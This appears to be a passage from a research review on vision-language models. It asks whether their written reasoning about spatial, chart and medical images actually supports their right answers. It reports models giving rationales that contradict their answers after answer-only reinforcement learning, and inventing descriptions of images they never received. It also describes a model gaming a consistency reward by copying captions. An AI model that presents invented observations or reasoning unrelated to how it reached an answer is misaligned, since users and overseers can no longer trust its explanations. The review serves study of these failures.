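For rotations, *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing rationales with answers. In one of its tasks, a picture shows a shape made of coloured cubes above four other shapes, one of which is the same shape rotated. People chose the right shape about 81 percent of the time. The researchers knew the true axis and angle for each question, so they could compare them with the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

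The model got 48 of 149 questions right, or 32.2 percent. It was right on 22 of 68 rotations mainly about the x-axis, 11 of 39 about the y-axis and 15 of 42 about the z-axis. These differences are small enough to be chance, though Sinha and colleagues see them as evidence that the model handles some axes better than others. The overall score is also so close to the 25 percent expected from guessing that there is little sign the model could handle any axis.

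The researchers also report wrong answers with correct justifications, saying that in 61.1 percent of cases the model described the true rotation but chose the wrong shape. This figure matches 91 of the 149 questions, which would mean that about nine in ten of the model's 101 wrong answers came with a correct description. However, the figure is hard to interpret because they also say in the same passage that the angles were wrong or did not match the axes. The descriptions may therefore have been correct about the axis but not about the whole rotation.

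A piece of model reasoning printed in the paper shows that such descriptions can have little to do with the picture. It describes option A as a 90-degree clockwise turn, with the blue block at the bottom and the red block at the top, and as the opposite of the original. It describes option B as a 180-degree turn, with the blocks in exactly the same places, and as the same as the original. At least one of these statements must be false, whichever option is correct.

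The models' wrong answers did not reveal a consistent mistake either. Each question had one wrong option that closely resembled the correct one, such as its mirror image. A model that confused reflections with rotations should choose that option more often than the other wrong ones, but the models that Sinha and colleagues examined showed no clear tendency to do so.

Sinha and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning on several of their tasks. It sometimes reached the right answer by matching colours or positions instead of working out the transformation, though they don't report how often. In a rotation question, a model that does this could name any axis without changing its answer.

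### The patient's left and the viewer's left

On medical scans, left and right are commonly defined either by the patient's body or by the picture. A standard CT cross-section shows the body as if viewed from the feet of a patient lying face up, so the patient's right side is on the left of the picture. The liver is normally to the right of the stomach in the patient's frame, but it appears to the left of it on the scan.

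Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, used this difference to test whether models answer from the image or from learned anatomy. For 4,878 cross-sections of the abdomen, they asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" A separate program located the organs, and the researchers compared the two organs' centres to find the correct answer. They instructed the models to rely on the image instead of anatomy, and scored left and right as they appear in the image.

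They also rotated and mirrored the scans at random, which changes whether a model that always answers from anatomy is right. Such a model always answers "yes" to the question about the liver and the stomach.

| Version of the scan | Where the patient's right side appears | Correct answer from the picture | Is "yes" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Left | No | No |
| Mirrored left to right | Right | Yes | Yes |
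| Turned 180° | Right | Yes | Yes |
| Mirrored and turned 180° | Left | No | No |
| Turned 90° either way | Top or bottom | Depends on the organs' other positions | Sometimes |

Anatomical knowledge therefore gives the wrong answer on an ordinary scan and the right one on some of the altered scans. For example, a model shown a mirrored scan might explain, "The liver is on the right side of the body, so it is to the right of the stomach." The answer is right, but the explanation uses the patient's frame for a question about the picture.

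Wolf and colleagues scored the answers to the left-right questions in both frames:

| Model | Correct in the picture | Correct by normal anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o did no better than guessing (about 50 percent) at saying where the organs were in the picture, but three-quarters of its answers agreed with normal anatomy. The researchers then put markers on the organs and left their names out of the question, asking, for example, "Is the letter A below the letter B?" GPT-4o's score in the picture's frame rose to more than 85 percent, and Pixtral's to more than 75 percent. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers used both markers and names. The names seem to have led both models away from answers they could get from the picture.

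It is less clear why GPT-4o gave the anatomical answer. It may have ignored the scan, or looked at it and answered in the patient's frame, as a radiologist might. Both would produce the same answer for a patient with normal anatomy. Researchers could distinguish between them using scans of people whose organs are on the opposite side from usual, with the patient's left and right marked on the image.

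GPT-4o and Pixtral did better than chance on scans that were either mirrored or turned 180 degrees, as expected if they were using anatomy. But a model that relied on anatomy should also have done much worse than chance on ordinary scans, and Wolf and colleagues say only that scores on all the other versions of the scan were at chance level. These scores may include questions about above and below, which would make the pattern harder to see.

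In *When Vision-Language Models Look but Don't See*, Bravo, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used 2,796 endoscopy images from 380 patients and 3,678 yes-or-no questions about the positions of the stomach's surfaces. They asked each question about the original image, a flipped version and a rotated version. When the questions used anatomical names, GPT-4o was right on 68 percent of the original images, 61 percent of the flipped ones and 46 percent of the rotated ones. With markers instead of names, it scored 87 percent.

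We would expect this pattern from a model that has learned where the surfaces usually appear in endoscopy pictures. That knowledge would help with a normal view but lead to wrong answers when the view changes. A left-right flip does not affect questions about above and below, which may be why flipping hurt performance less than rotation did.

GPT-4o's score was 22 percentage points lower on the rotated images than on the originals, so at least 22 of every 100 questions went from right to wrong. This is about a third of the 68 it first got right. Those right answers depended on the usual orientation, though some may still have come from the picture, since a rotated view could be harder to read. A doctor who saw only the original images could not have told which right answers would fail.

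### Right answers that match a blank image

Another way to look for answers that do not come from the picture is to compare them with the answers a model gives when the image is blank. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, 65.8 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers to the left-right questions in CV-Bench matched the answer it gave with a blank image, and so did 49.9 percent of its correct answers.

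If a model gives the same right answer with the photograph and with a blank image, that proves very little about whether it used the photograph when there are only two options. Suppose a model says "left" whenever the image is blank. "Left" is correct for about half of the questions, so even if the model read every photograph perfectly, about half of its right answers would match its blank-image answers.

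A better test is to mirror the photograph, which reverses the correct answer. The paper's figures are enough to calculate how many correct answers to the 383 left-right questions stayed the same after mirroring, and so became wrong.

| Model | Right on the original | Also right on the mirrored version | Right answers that did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 280 | 186 | 94 (34%) |
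| InternVL3-2B | 276 | 244 | 32 (12%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 357 | 335 | 22 (6%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 345 | 327 | 18 (5%) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 357 | 344 | 13 (4%) |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 345 right answers, and about 172 of them matched its answer to a blank image. Only 18 of the 345 stayed the same when the photograph was mirrored, so at least 154 of the matching answers depended on the picture. A match with the blank-image answer is therefore not enough to show that the model ignored the image.

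The mirror test shows a much larger problem with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model chose "left" for 71 percent of the questions, although "left" was the correct answer for only 48 percent. A third of its right answers stayed the same when the photograph was mirrored, and many of these probably came from its preference for "left". The models answered only with an option letter, so there were no rationales to check.

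A model that gives the same answer after the picture changes may still have used the picture. The researchers also turned photographs upside down and asked whether one object was on or under another. Depending on the model, 28 to 50 percent of the answers stayed the same. Some of these may have been correct in a different frame. In an upside-down photograph of a mug on a table, the mug appears below the tabletop, but the table is still holding it up. A model that answers "on" may be using the direction of gravity in the original scene instead of the top and bottom of the picture.

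## Training on answers alone: reasoning that contradicts the answer

Most of the tests described so far score only the answer, and so does a common way of training models to reason. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model writes several responses to each question, a program compares only the final answers with an answer key, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. This method has improved models' results in mathematics and coding, and developers now also use it for questions about images. But a response can get full marks even if its reasoning contradicts its answer, and several research groups have found that such contradictions often become more common as training continues.

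### How a contradictory response earns full marks

The studies in this section use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each response with the model's other responses to the same question. If a response earns a reward r, and the rewards in its group have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, its advantage is

(r − μ) / σ.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

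Take the question from Kancheti and colleagues about whether a lamp or a pillow is closer to the camera. In their training, the model writes five responses to each question. Half of the reward is for the right answer and half is for following the required format. Suppose all five responses follow the format, three give the right answer, "pillow", and two answer "lamp". The right responses earn 1 and the wrong ones earn 0.5, so

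μ = (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8

σ = √[(3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.3²) / 5] ≈ 0.245.

Each right response has an advantage of about +0.82, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −1.22.

Suppose one of the right responses argues that the lamp is closer and then answers "pillow". It also gets +0.82. The advantage applies to the whole response, so training makes the false argument more likely along with the right answer. A wrong response that makes the same argument but answers "lamp" gets −1.22. The model can therefore raise its score by changing only the final answer.

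This explains how contradictions can survive training. For them to become more common, the model must also be able to reach the right answer without relying on its written reasoning, such as by the direct route from image to answer described in the first section.

### Accuracy and inconsistency rise together

Kancheti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on about 45,000 chains of thought from a larger model, then with GRPO on about 49,000 questions. Over 1,000 steps of GRPO, its average accuracy on seven spatial benchmarks rose from 57.7 to 65.1 percent, but the share of responses with inconsistent reasoning also rose, from 7.4 to 26.1 percent (24.5 percent in the paper's abstract). The rate was highest, at 57.1 percent, on MindCube, a set of questions about scenes shown in several images. Two spatial models from other groups, TreeVGR and ViGoRL-Spatial, had rates of 26.0 and 16.2 percent.

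These rates cover all responses, so they do not show how many right answers came with contradictory reasoning. After training, about 35 percent of responses had wrong answers and 26 percent were inconsistent. The share of right answers with inconsistent reasoning could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all the inconsistent responses had wrong answers, to about 40 percent, if they all had right ones. The judge model was also told to count reasoning that ended ambiguously as inconsistent, so some of these responses may not have argued for another option.

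Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, separately counted right answers that the reasoning supported, though on mathematical and general questions about images instead of spatial ones. Training on answers alone raised the same base model's accuracy from 49.0 to 53.6 percent, but the share of responses with both a right answer and reasoning that supported it rose only from 47.3 to 47.4 percent. Nearly all of the net gain therefore came from right answers that the reasoning did not support. These made up about 3 percent of right answers before training and 12 percent afterwards.

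In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected about 719,000 responses from four models at early, middle and late stages of training. At every stage, some responses contained reasoning that contradicted the answer, and these often became more common as training went on. They were less common on perception tasks, which included spatial questions, than on mathematics and visual puzzles. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. We would expect this if the models were getting their answers from the image without relying on the reasoning.

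Kancheti and colleagues' scores also fit this explanation. Before they trained it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.2 percent when it answered directly and 59.7 percent when it reasoned first. After training, it scored 65.2 percent when it reasoned first, only one point above its original score for direct answering. GRPO may have helped partly by making the model's reasoning less likely to lead it away from answers it could already get from the picture. It must have had some other effect too, because accuracy on MindCube rose to 41.7 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for direct answering.

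### False captions and planted reasoning

If a model's answer does not depend on its reasoning, false reasoning should not change it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with five open models that other groups had made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and wrote a false claim to support it. They used the claim in two ways:

- In the Wrong-Caption test, it appears as a description of the image before the question. For example, the caption might say that a lamp is not above a table when it is.
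- In the Wrong-Think test, it appears at the start of the model's own chain of thought, and the model has to continue from there.

Both tests lowered accuracy substantially, so the models relied on the text to some extent. The text's content mattered more than its presence, since an uninformative caption, "This is an image", made little difference and a true caption raised accuracy. Adding "But I could be wrong" to a false caption recovered some of the lost accuracy, but adding a similar disclaimer to a true caption lowered accuracy. The models seem to have responded to the wording without checking the claim against the picture.

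False claims also affected where models located objects in another test, which required them to draw a box around an object that matched a description. When the researchers planted the thought that the object was on the opposite side of the picture, one model, SpaceR, drew boxes that overlapped 80 percent less with the correct ones.

Many answers remained correct despite the false claims, although the reasoning was often wrong. In one Wrong-Think example, the planted text placed some yellow apples at the top of the picture. SpaceR continued the argument by describing four boxes in the picture, with the yellow apples in the top one. It concluded that the apples were at the top, but then chose the correct answer, "bottom right".

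ViGoRL-Spatial did something similar with a photograph of books and shelves. Given a false caption that the shelves were closer to the camera, the model repeated the claim in its reasoning and answered "shelves". When the researchers added the disclaimer, its reasoning still concluded that the shelves were closer, citing their size, detail and shadows, but it gave the correct answer, "books".

When given false captions, the open models gave right answers with inconsistent reasoning in about 10 to 15 percent of responses. Contradictions were more common in the Wrong-Think test, but that test makes them hard to avoid, because a model that starts from a false claim can reach the right answer only by openly correcting the claim or by contradicting it. More telling, the models that handled false text best also had the most inconsistent reasoning on ordinary questions without false text.

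SpaceR was one of the models whose accuracy held up well, and its confidence helps to explain why. Zhao and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to the correct option on the ordinary question, then tested how well this predicted which answers would survive the planted reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 means the probability is no help and 1 means it perfectly separates the answers that survived from those that changed, SpaceR scored 0.945, Vision-R1 0.637 and VLAA-Thinker 0.611. SpaceR apparently kept answers to which it already gave a high probability, whatever the text said. The other two were more likely to follow the text to a wrong answer, so their reasoning was more consistent with their answers but their accuracy fell more. Zhang's small open models, described in the first section, also tended to follow the spatial relation they had written.

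Models occasionally corrected an error openly in their reasoning. In one example, Vision-R1's chain of thought began with a planted claim that a boat was far from some potted plants. The model then checked the claim, concluded that the boat and plants were next to each other, and gave the right answer. However, it supported the correction by quoting a description that it had apparently made up, as if the photograph were a piece of text. Its reasoning also raised the possibility of a mistake in the image.

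### More training and better models

To see how these contradictions develop, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial and counting questions and, in some runs, geometry problems. Accuracy rose, but the reasoning generally became less consistent with the answers, even on ordinary questions. They call this a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, using "faithfulness" to mean this consistency.

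They also added true and false captions and opening thoughts to 40 percent of the spatial and counting questions during training. The model became much better at resisting false captions and somewhat better at resisting false opening thoughts, but the gap between accuracy and consistency still grew.

Zhao and colleagues tested four closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which is now among the strongest models. False text lowered their accuracy less than it lowered the open models', and their reasoning agreed with their answers much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and the hardest to mislead. Training a model to reason therefore does not have to produce as many contradictions as the open models showed.

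The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because the researchers could not plant text directly in a closed model's chain of thought and instead instructed the model to begin with it. These models also do some private reasoning before they write anything the user sees. They may therefore have settled on an answer before writing the visible reasoning, which would make it easier for the reasoning to agree with the answer.

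Consistent reasoning did not always lead to the right answer either. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a picture of four bananas with a caption that said there were none. It counted the bananas correctly and identified the conflict, but it treated the caption as a premise of the question and answered "0".

### Rewarding consistency as well

An obvious remedy is to reward consistency. Kancheti and colleagues' method, Faithful GRPO, still aims for the highest task reward, but it sets minimum averages for three other scores. (The name refers to consistency and grounding, and not to what caused the answer.)

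- **Consistency:** whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The minimum is 0.95.
- **Grounding of sentences:** the share of sentences about the image that are correct. The minimum is 0.95.
- **Grounding of boxes:** this measures how well the boxes that the model draws around objects match the correct ones. The minimum is 0.7.

The first two scores come from the kind of judge models described in the first section. These scores count only responses with right answers, because otherwise the model could raise them by giving wrong answers with tidy reasoning.

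Each score has a multiplier, λ, that determines how much it affects training. It starts at 1, and after each batch of questions it changes to

λ + 0.05 × (minimum − batch average),

within limits of 0 and 5. If 80 percent of the right answers in a batch have consistent reasoning, the multiplier for consistency rises from 1 to 1.0075. If all of them do, it falls to 0.9975. The pressure therefore builds up for as long as the model falls short.

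Faithful GRPO also calculates a separate advantage for each score, multiplies it by λ, and adds it to the task advantage. A simpler approach is to add or multiply the scores to get a single reward before calculating the advantage. The table shows how these choices would affect the five responses about the lamp and the pillow. It leaves out differences in grounding and, for separate advantages, compares consistency only among the right responses.

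| Reward | Right, consistent (2 responses) | Right, contradictory (1) | Wrong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | +0.82 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Consistency added | +1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
| Accuracy multiplied by consistency | +1.22 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Separate advantages, λ = 1 | +1.52 | −0.60 | −1.22 |

Adding a consistency reward to the correctness reward neither encourages nor discourages a response whose reasoning contradicts its correct answer. Multiplying the two rewards treats that response exactly like a wrong answer. Computing a separate advantage for each reward discourages the response, but less strongly than it discourages a wrong answer.

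Kancheti and colleagues tried all four approaches:

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and box scores added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and box scores multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Faithful GRPO, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Faithful GRPO, all three scores, λ fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Faithful GRPO, all three scores, λ adjusted | 67.2% | 1.7% |

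The method worked nearly as well with fixed multipliers, so most of the benefit came from the separate advantages. Kancheti and colleagues give two explanations for this. The better one is that separate advantages put the scores on a common scale, so that a score with a large spread does not dominate the others. The other is that they prevent a score from cancelling out when it is the same for every response to a question, but this cannot be the reason, because five equal scores produce an advantage of zero under either approach.

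It is less clear why multiplying the accuracy and consistency rewards left so much inconsistency, even though it penalises contradictory responses more than adding them does. One possible reason is that when none of the five responses to a question is both right and consistent, they all get the same combined reward, so the model learns nothing about accuracy or consistency from that question.

The fall in inconsistency is too large to be due to chance, and the researchers used a different judge for the final test, so the model had not simply learned to score well with the training judge. The two-point gain in accuracy is less certain, because in Zhao and colleagues' training runs, changing only the random seed sometimes made more difference than changing the training data.

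Other attempts to reward consistency have had mixed results. Cao and colleagues also used separate advantages, with a small model judging consistency. On CV-Bench, inconsistency fell for all four of their models, but by only about one percentage point for three of them. On a set of visual puzzles, it fell from 16.3 to 3.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but stayed at almost 100 percent for the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B. Its accuracy on the puzzles still rose from 51.1 to 63.4 percent, so its answers improved without its reasoning becoming more consistent. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write reasoning too thin for a consistency reward to improve. They also count reasoning without a clear conclusion as inconsistent, which may explain much of the smallest model's high rate.

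Jia and colleagues had a judge rank the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning, and gave the better ones a higher reward. With this method, 54.7 percent of responses were both correct and consistent, compared with 47.4 percent after training on answers alone. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) uses a slowly changing copy of the model to check how well the reasoning supports the answer. This raised consistency from 57.9 to 82.4 percent and also improved accuracy.

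### Agreement without good reasons

A consistency reward checks whether the reasoning matches the answer, so a false or invalid rationale can pass. Kancheti and colleagues' grounding scores are meant to catch false claims, and they helped. The share of correct sentences about the image rose from 72.7 to 86.0 percent on average, and from 37.3 to 60.1 percent on MindCube. Even after Faithful GRPO had removed nearly all of the contradictions, about four in ten of the model's claims about the MindCube images were false.

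A rationale can pass both judges and still be invalid, like the earlier one that called the mug nearer because it was left of the vase. Neither judge checks whether one true claim follows from another. An axis error could also pass. If a model names the wrong axis for the half turn of a letter E but chooses the right picture, the consistency judge will find a match, and the grounding judge would have to work out the rotation to detect the error.

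The Faithful GRPO model's reasoning about the lamp and the pillow has a similar weakness. Its output gives the pillow's larger and more prominent appearance as the reason it is closer, then repeats this twice in slightly different words. The conclusion is right and now agrees with the answer. But a pillow can look larger than a lamp without being closer, since the two may differ in actual size.

A consistency reward also does not establish what caused the answer. A model can earn the reward by learning to base its answer on its reasoning, which would make its rationales more faithful, but it can also earn it without that improvement, by learning to write reasoning that suits an answer it has already reached.

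There is some evidence that rewarding models for reasoning that agrees with their answers can have bad results. In one set of runs, Zhao and colleagues gave credit only for answers that were both right and consistent with the model's reasoning, and included true and false captions in the training data. Training was unstable, and the model began to copy captions. One test picture showed carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a caption that called them celery sticks. The model repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". A model trained on the same kinds of captions without the consistency reward wrote its own description of the picture and answered correctly. The researchers suspect that copying was an easy way to earn the reward whenever the caption was true.

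Changing the question during training is another way to check how an answer depends on the reasoning or the image. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps the model's reasoning but shuffles the answer options. If the reasoning supports "pillow", the model should still choose "pillow" when that option moves from B to A. This detects a model that has only learned to favour a letter, but on its own it would not detect one whose reasoning supports "lamp" while it takes "pillow" directly from the image both times.

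*The Art of Interrogation* instead rewards answers that are consistent with each other when the image is flipped or the objects in the question are swapped. This method needs no labeled answers and came close to the accuracy of training with them. It should discourage a model from answering "left" regardless of the image. But it checks only the answers, so a model whose errors cancel, as in the earlier example of the person facing the camera, could still earn the reward.

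## False descriptions behind right answers in photographs, charts and medical cases

Models also give ungrounded rationales for right answers to ordinary questions about photographs, charts and medical images. How common these rationales seem depends on what researchers count. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and makes five claims about each image. Fifty of its 500 claims are false, and they appear in 30 responses, 20 of which have right answers. Then 10 percent of claims are false, 30 percent of responses contain a false claim, and 25 percent of right answers come with one. Only the last figure measures how often a right answer comes with a false description, and few studies report it.

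### Photographs

Uppaal and colleagues use a judge model to count false claims about an image. The judge first writes its own description of the image, then splits the rationale into steps and picks out the perception steps, which report something visible. It marks each of these as true or false. The score is the share of all perception steps in the dataset that are false.

Uppaal and colleagues tested ThinkLite-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained to reason, on three benchmarks:

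| Benchmark | False perception steps | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% |
| MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% |

The model made the fewest false claims on MMVP, where it also got the fewest answers right. The benchmarks differ in many ways, but a low rate of false claims doesn't guarantee a high score. On MMVP, the rates of false claims for three similar models ranged from 6.9 to 11.8 percent.

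The share of rationales with at least one false claim must be higher than the share of false steps if errors are spread out. Two people who checked a sample of 300 rationales found an average of about 3.3 perception steps in each. If every step had an independent 13.4 percent chance of being false, the share of rationales with a false step would be

1 − (1 − 0.134)^3.3 ≈ 0.38.

The real share is probably lower than 38 percent, because errors tend to cluster. One rationale in the sample had eight errors. These rates also cover all responses, including those with wrong answers.

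In *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined chains of thought that InternVL3.5-8B, another open model, wrote for RealWorldQA, a benchmark of 765 questions about everyday scenes. They marked each spatial claim as supported by the image, contradicted by it or inconclusive. The model's answer was right 51.1 percent of the time when the image supported every claim, and 34.4 percent of the time when it contradicted at least one.

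Yang and colleagues do not give the sizes of the two groups, which we need to find the share of right answers that came with a false claim, but their other figures imply a minimum. The smallest groups that can produce a score of 34.41 percent are 93 chains with 32 right answers and 186 chains with 64. With only 765 questions, a group of 93 would be too small to give the reported significance (p < 0.001). So at least 186 chains probably contained a false claim, and at least 64 of those led to right answers. Even if the other 579 chains were all free of false claims, they would add only about 296 right answers. At least 64 of 360 right answers, or about 18 percent, would then have a false claim behind them. This estimate assumes one chain per question and leaves out chains whose only doubtful claims were inconclusive.

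Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker that uses the same three labels. It works only in the camera's frame, so "left of" means further left in the picture and "in front of" means closer to the camera. In the earlier floor plan, the ball is on the person's left but on the right side of the picture. If a rationale correctly placed the ball on the person's left, the checker could interpret this in the camera's frame and mark it as contradicted. The checker also doesn't account for which way people face or the axis something turns around, so it would miss many of the frame and axis errors described earlier.

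### Charts

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in one year and 55 in the next, and a model is asked which year was better. It correctly chooses the second year and explains that sales rose from 38 to 55 after a new product came out. The model misread 40 as 38, and the chart contains nothing about a new product.

In *Beyond Answer Correctness*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Dahiya and Saini checked a model's answers to 200 questions from the benchmark ChartQA-Pro for claims that the charts did not support. The model got nearly all the answers right, but 87.1 percent of the right answers came with such claims. They then trained the model in two stages, first to understand charts and then to limit its explanations to what the charts show. This reduced the share to 35.7 percent.

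Both percentages are shares of right answers, which makes this one of the most direct measurements of the problem. But an unsupported claim is not always false. In the example, there might really have been a new product. A response also fails if it has even one unsupported claim, which makes long explanations more likely to fail than short ones.

The fall from 87.1 to 35.7 percent could come from more careful explanations, shorter ones or both. In an invented example where each claim has an independent 18.5 percent chance of being unsupported, about 87 percent of ten-claim explanations would contain at least one unsupported claim. For two-claim explanations the figure would be about 34 percent, even though the individual claims are no more reliable. A rate per claim, like the one Uppaal and colleagues use, would help separate these effects.

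### Medical images

The best-known medical study tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave it 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz in which each question has an image and five options. They asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine doctors from different specialties graded each part with access to the journal's official explanation.

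GPT-4V got 81.6 percent of the questions right, compared with 77.8 percent for the doctors when they could not look anything up. But 35.5 percent of its right answers had a flaw in at least one part of the rationale. The percentages correspond to 60 of 169 right answers, with flaws in these parts:

- the description of the image in 46 (27.2 percent)
- the reasoning in 21 (12.4 percent)
- the medical knowledge in 15 (8.9 percent)

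These add up to more than 60 because some rationales had more than one flawed part. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right option without giving a sound reason to rule out a similar eye condition.

GPT-4V is now several generations old. None of the later medical studies described here gives an equivalent rate for right answers, but they suggest that image descriptions have improved in some models. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (2025) describes earlier results from Japan's board examination for radiologists, in which GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, a close relative of GPT-4V, scored no better with the images than without them. Radiologists also rated its responses lower when it had the images.

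*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026) tested models from late 2025 on the same exam. Radiologists rated few of Gemini 3 Pro's image descriptions as poor. The Claude models scored slightly better with images than without, while GPT-5.1 showed no statistically significant gain. A good exam score therefore did not reliably show that a model had used the images.

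Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, read explanations from several models of the previous generation, including GPT-5, and found right answers justified with features that were not in the image. They also found that when a model misread an image, its later reasoning often built on the mistake instead of correcting it. They give examples but do not say how common either problem was.

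*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, each chosen because it had a feature that makes the obvious diagnosis misleading. A surgeon graded the 224 responses, and a panel of nineteen doctors then reviewed them. The systems tended to stop examining an image after the first finding and to rely on a misleading patient history over the scan. In most ordinary cases, the first finding is probably the important one and the history is accurate, so a system with these tendencies could often reach the right diagnosis, though its description of the scan might be incomplete or based partly on the history.

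### Descriptions without an image

A model can also describe an image it never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60 percent of the time. With the sort of extra instructions researchers often use in benchmarks, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

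The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose missing medical images, it reported diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. If an upload fails, a user may therefore get an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

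Models can give right answers along with invented descriptions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same set, it beat leading vision-language models and scored more than 10 percent higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

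If a model guesses that an X-ray shows fluid around the left lung and is correct, its explanation is true but unfaithful, because it presents a guess as an observation.

### How much the text gives away

Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models on six standard benchmarks with and without images. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their original accuracy on average. The benchmarks are harder to answer from text than this figure suggests, because a model that guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right.

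A similar test on spatial questions shows how much guessing can contribute to a score. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on Faithful GRPO, replaced the photographs in thirteen spatial benchmarks with plain grey images. Vision-G1, an open reasoning model, scored 63.3 percent with the real images and 44.5 percent with the grey ones. It kept 70 percent of its accuracy, but guessing alone would have scored 38.8 percent.

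A fairer measure subtracts the guessing rate from both scores. For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, this gives

(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) ≈ 0.57.

The table gives the same calculation for other results, including those of Gu and colleagues on Image Challenge questions.

| Model and questions | With image | Without image, or with grey image | Guessing | Share of above-guessing accuracy kept |
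|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 743 Image Challenge questions | 80.9% | 67.6% | 20% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA (medical cases) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 52% |
| GPT-5, 175 Image Challenge questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20% | 38% |
| Vision-G1, thirteen spatial benchmarks | 63.3% | 44.5% | 38.8% | 23% |

The wording of the medical questions seems to reveal much more about the answer than the wording of the spatial ones. Many describe a patient's symptoms, which may be enough to suggest a diagnosis. Those descriptions do not explain the result for the 175 questions that Gu and colleagues chose because clinicians agreed that the text alone was not enough to answer them. The models may have seen some of these questions in training, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in such quizzes.

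Gu and colleagues found evidence that the answer options helped GPT-5 answer questions without seeing the images. When they replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell from 37.7 to 20 percent, the level expected from guessing. With images, the same change made the questions easier and raised its score from 66.3 to 90.9 percent.

Asadi and colleagues tried to remove the questions that models could answer from text alone. They dropped every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, which is below chance. One reason is that this method keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so the remaining questions are unusually hard. But the low score also suggests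 that GPT-5.1 often gave the answer the text suggested even when it could see the image.

### Whether models use the image when they have it

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one, as the mirror-image tests described earlier showed. To test this with medical images, Gu and colleagues took 40 Image Challenge questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5 scored 83.3 percent with the original images and 51.7 percent with the new ones.

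Gu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its original answers. Since 83.3 percent of those were the old correct options, at most 16.7 percent could have matched the new ones. So GPT-5 must have changed its answer to fit the new image in at least 35 percent of cases. Part of the drop may also have come from the new images being harder to read. The result suggests that GPT-5 used the images much of the time, but not reliably.

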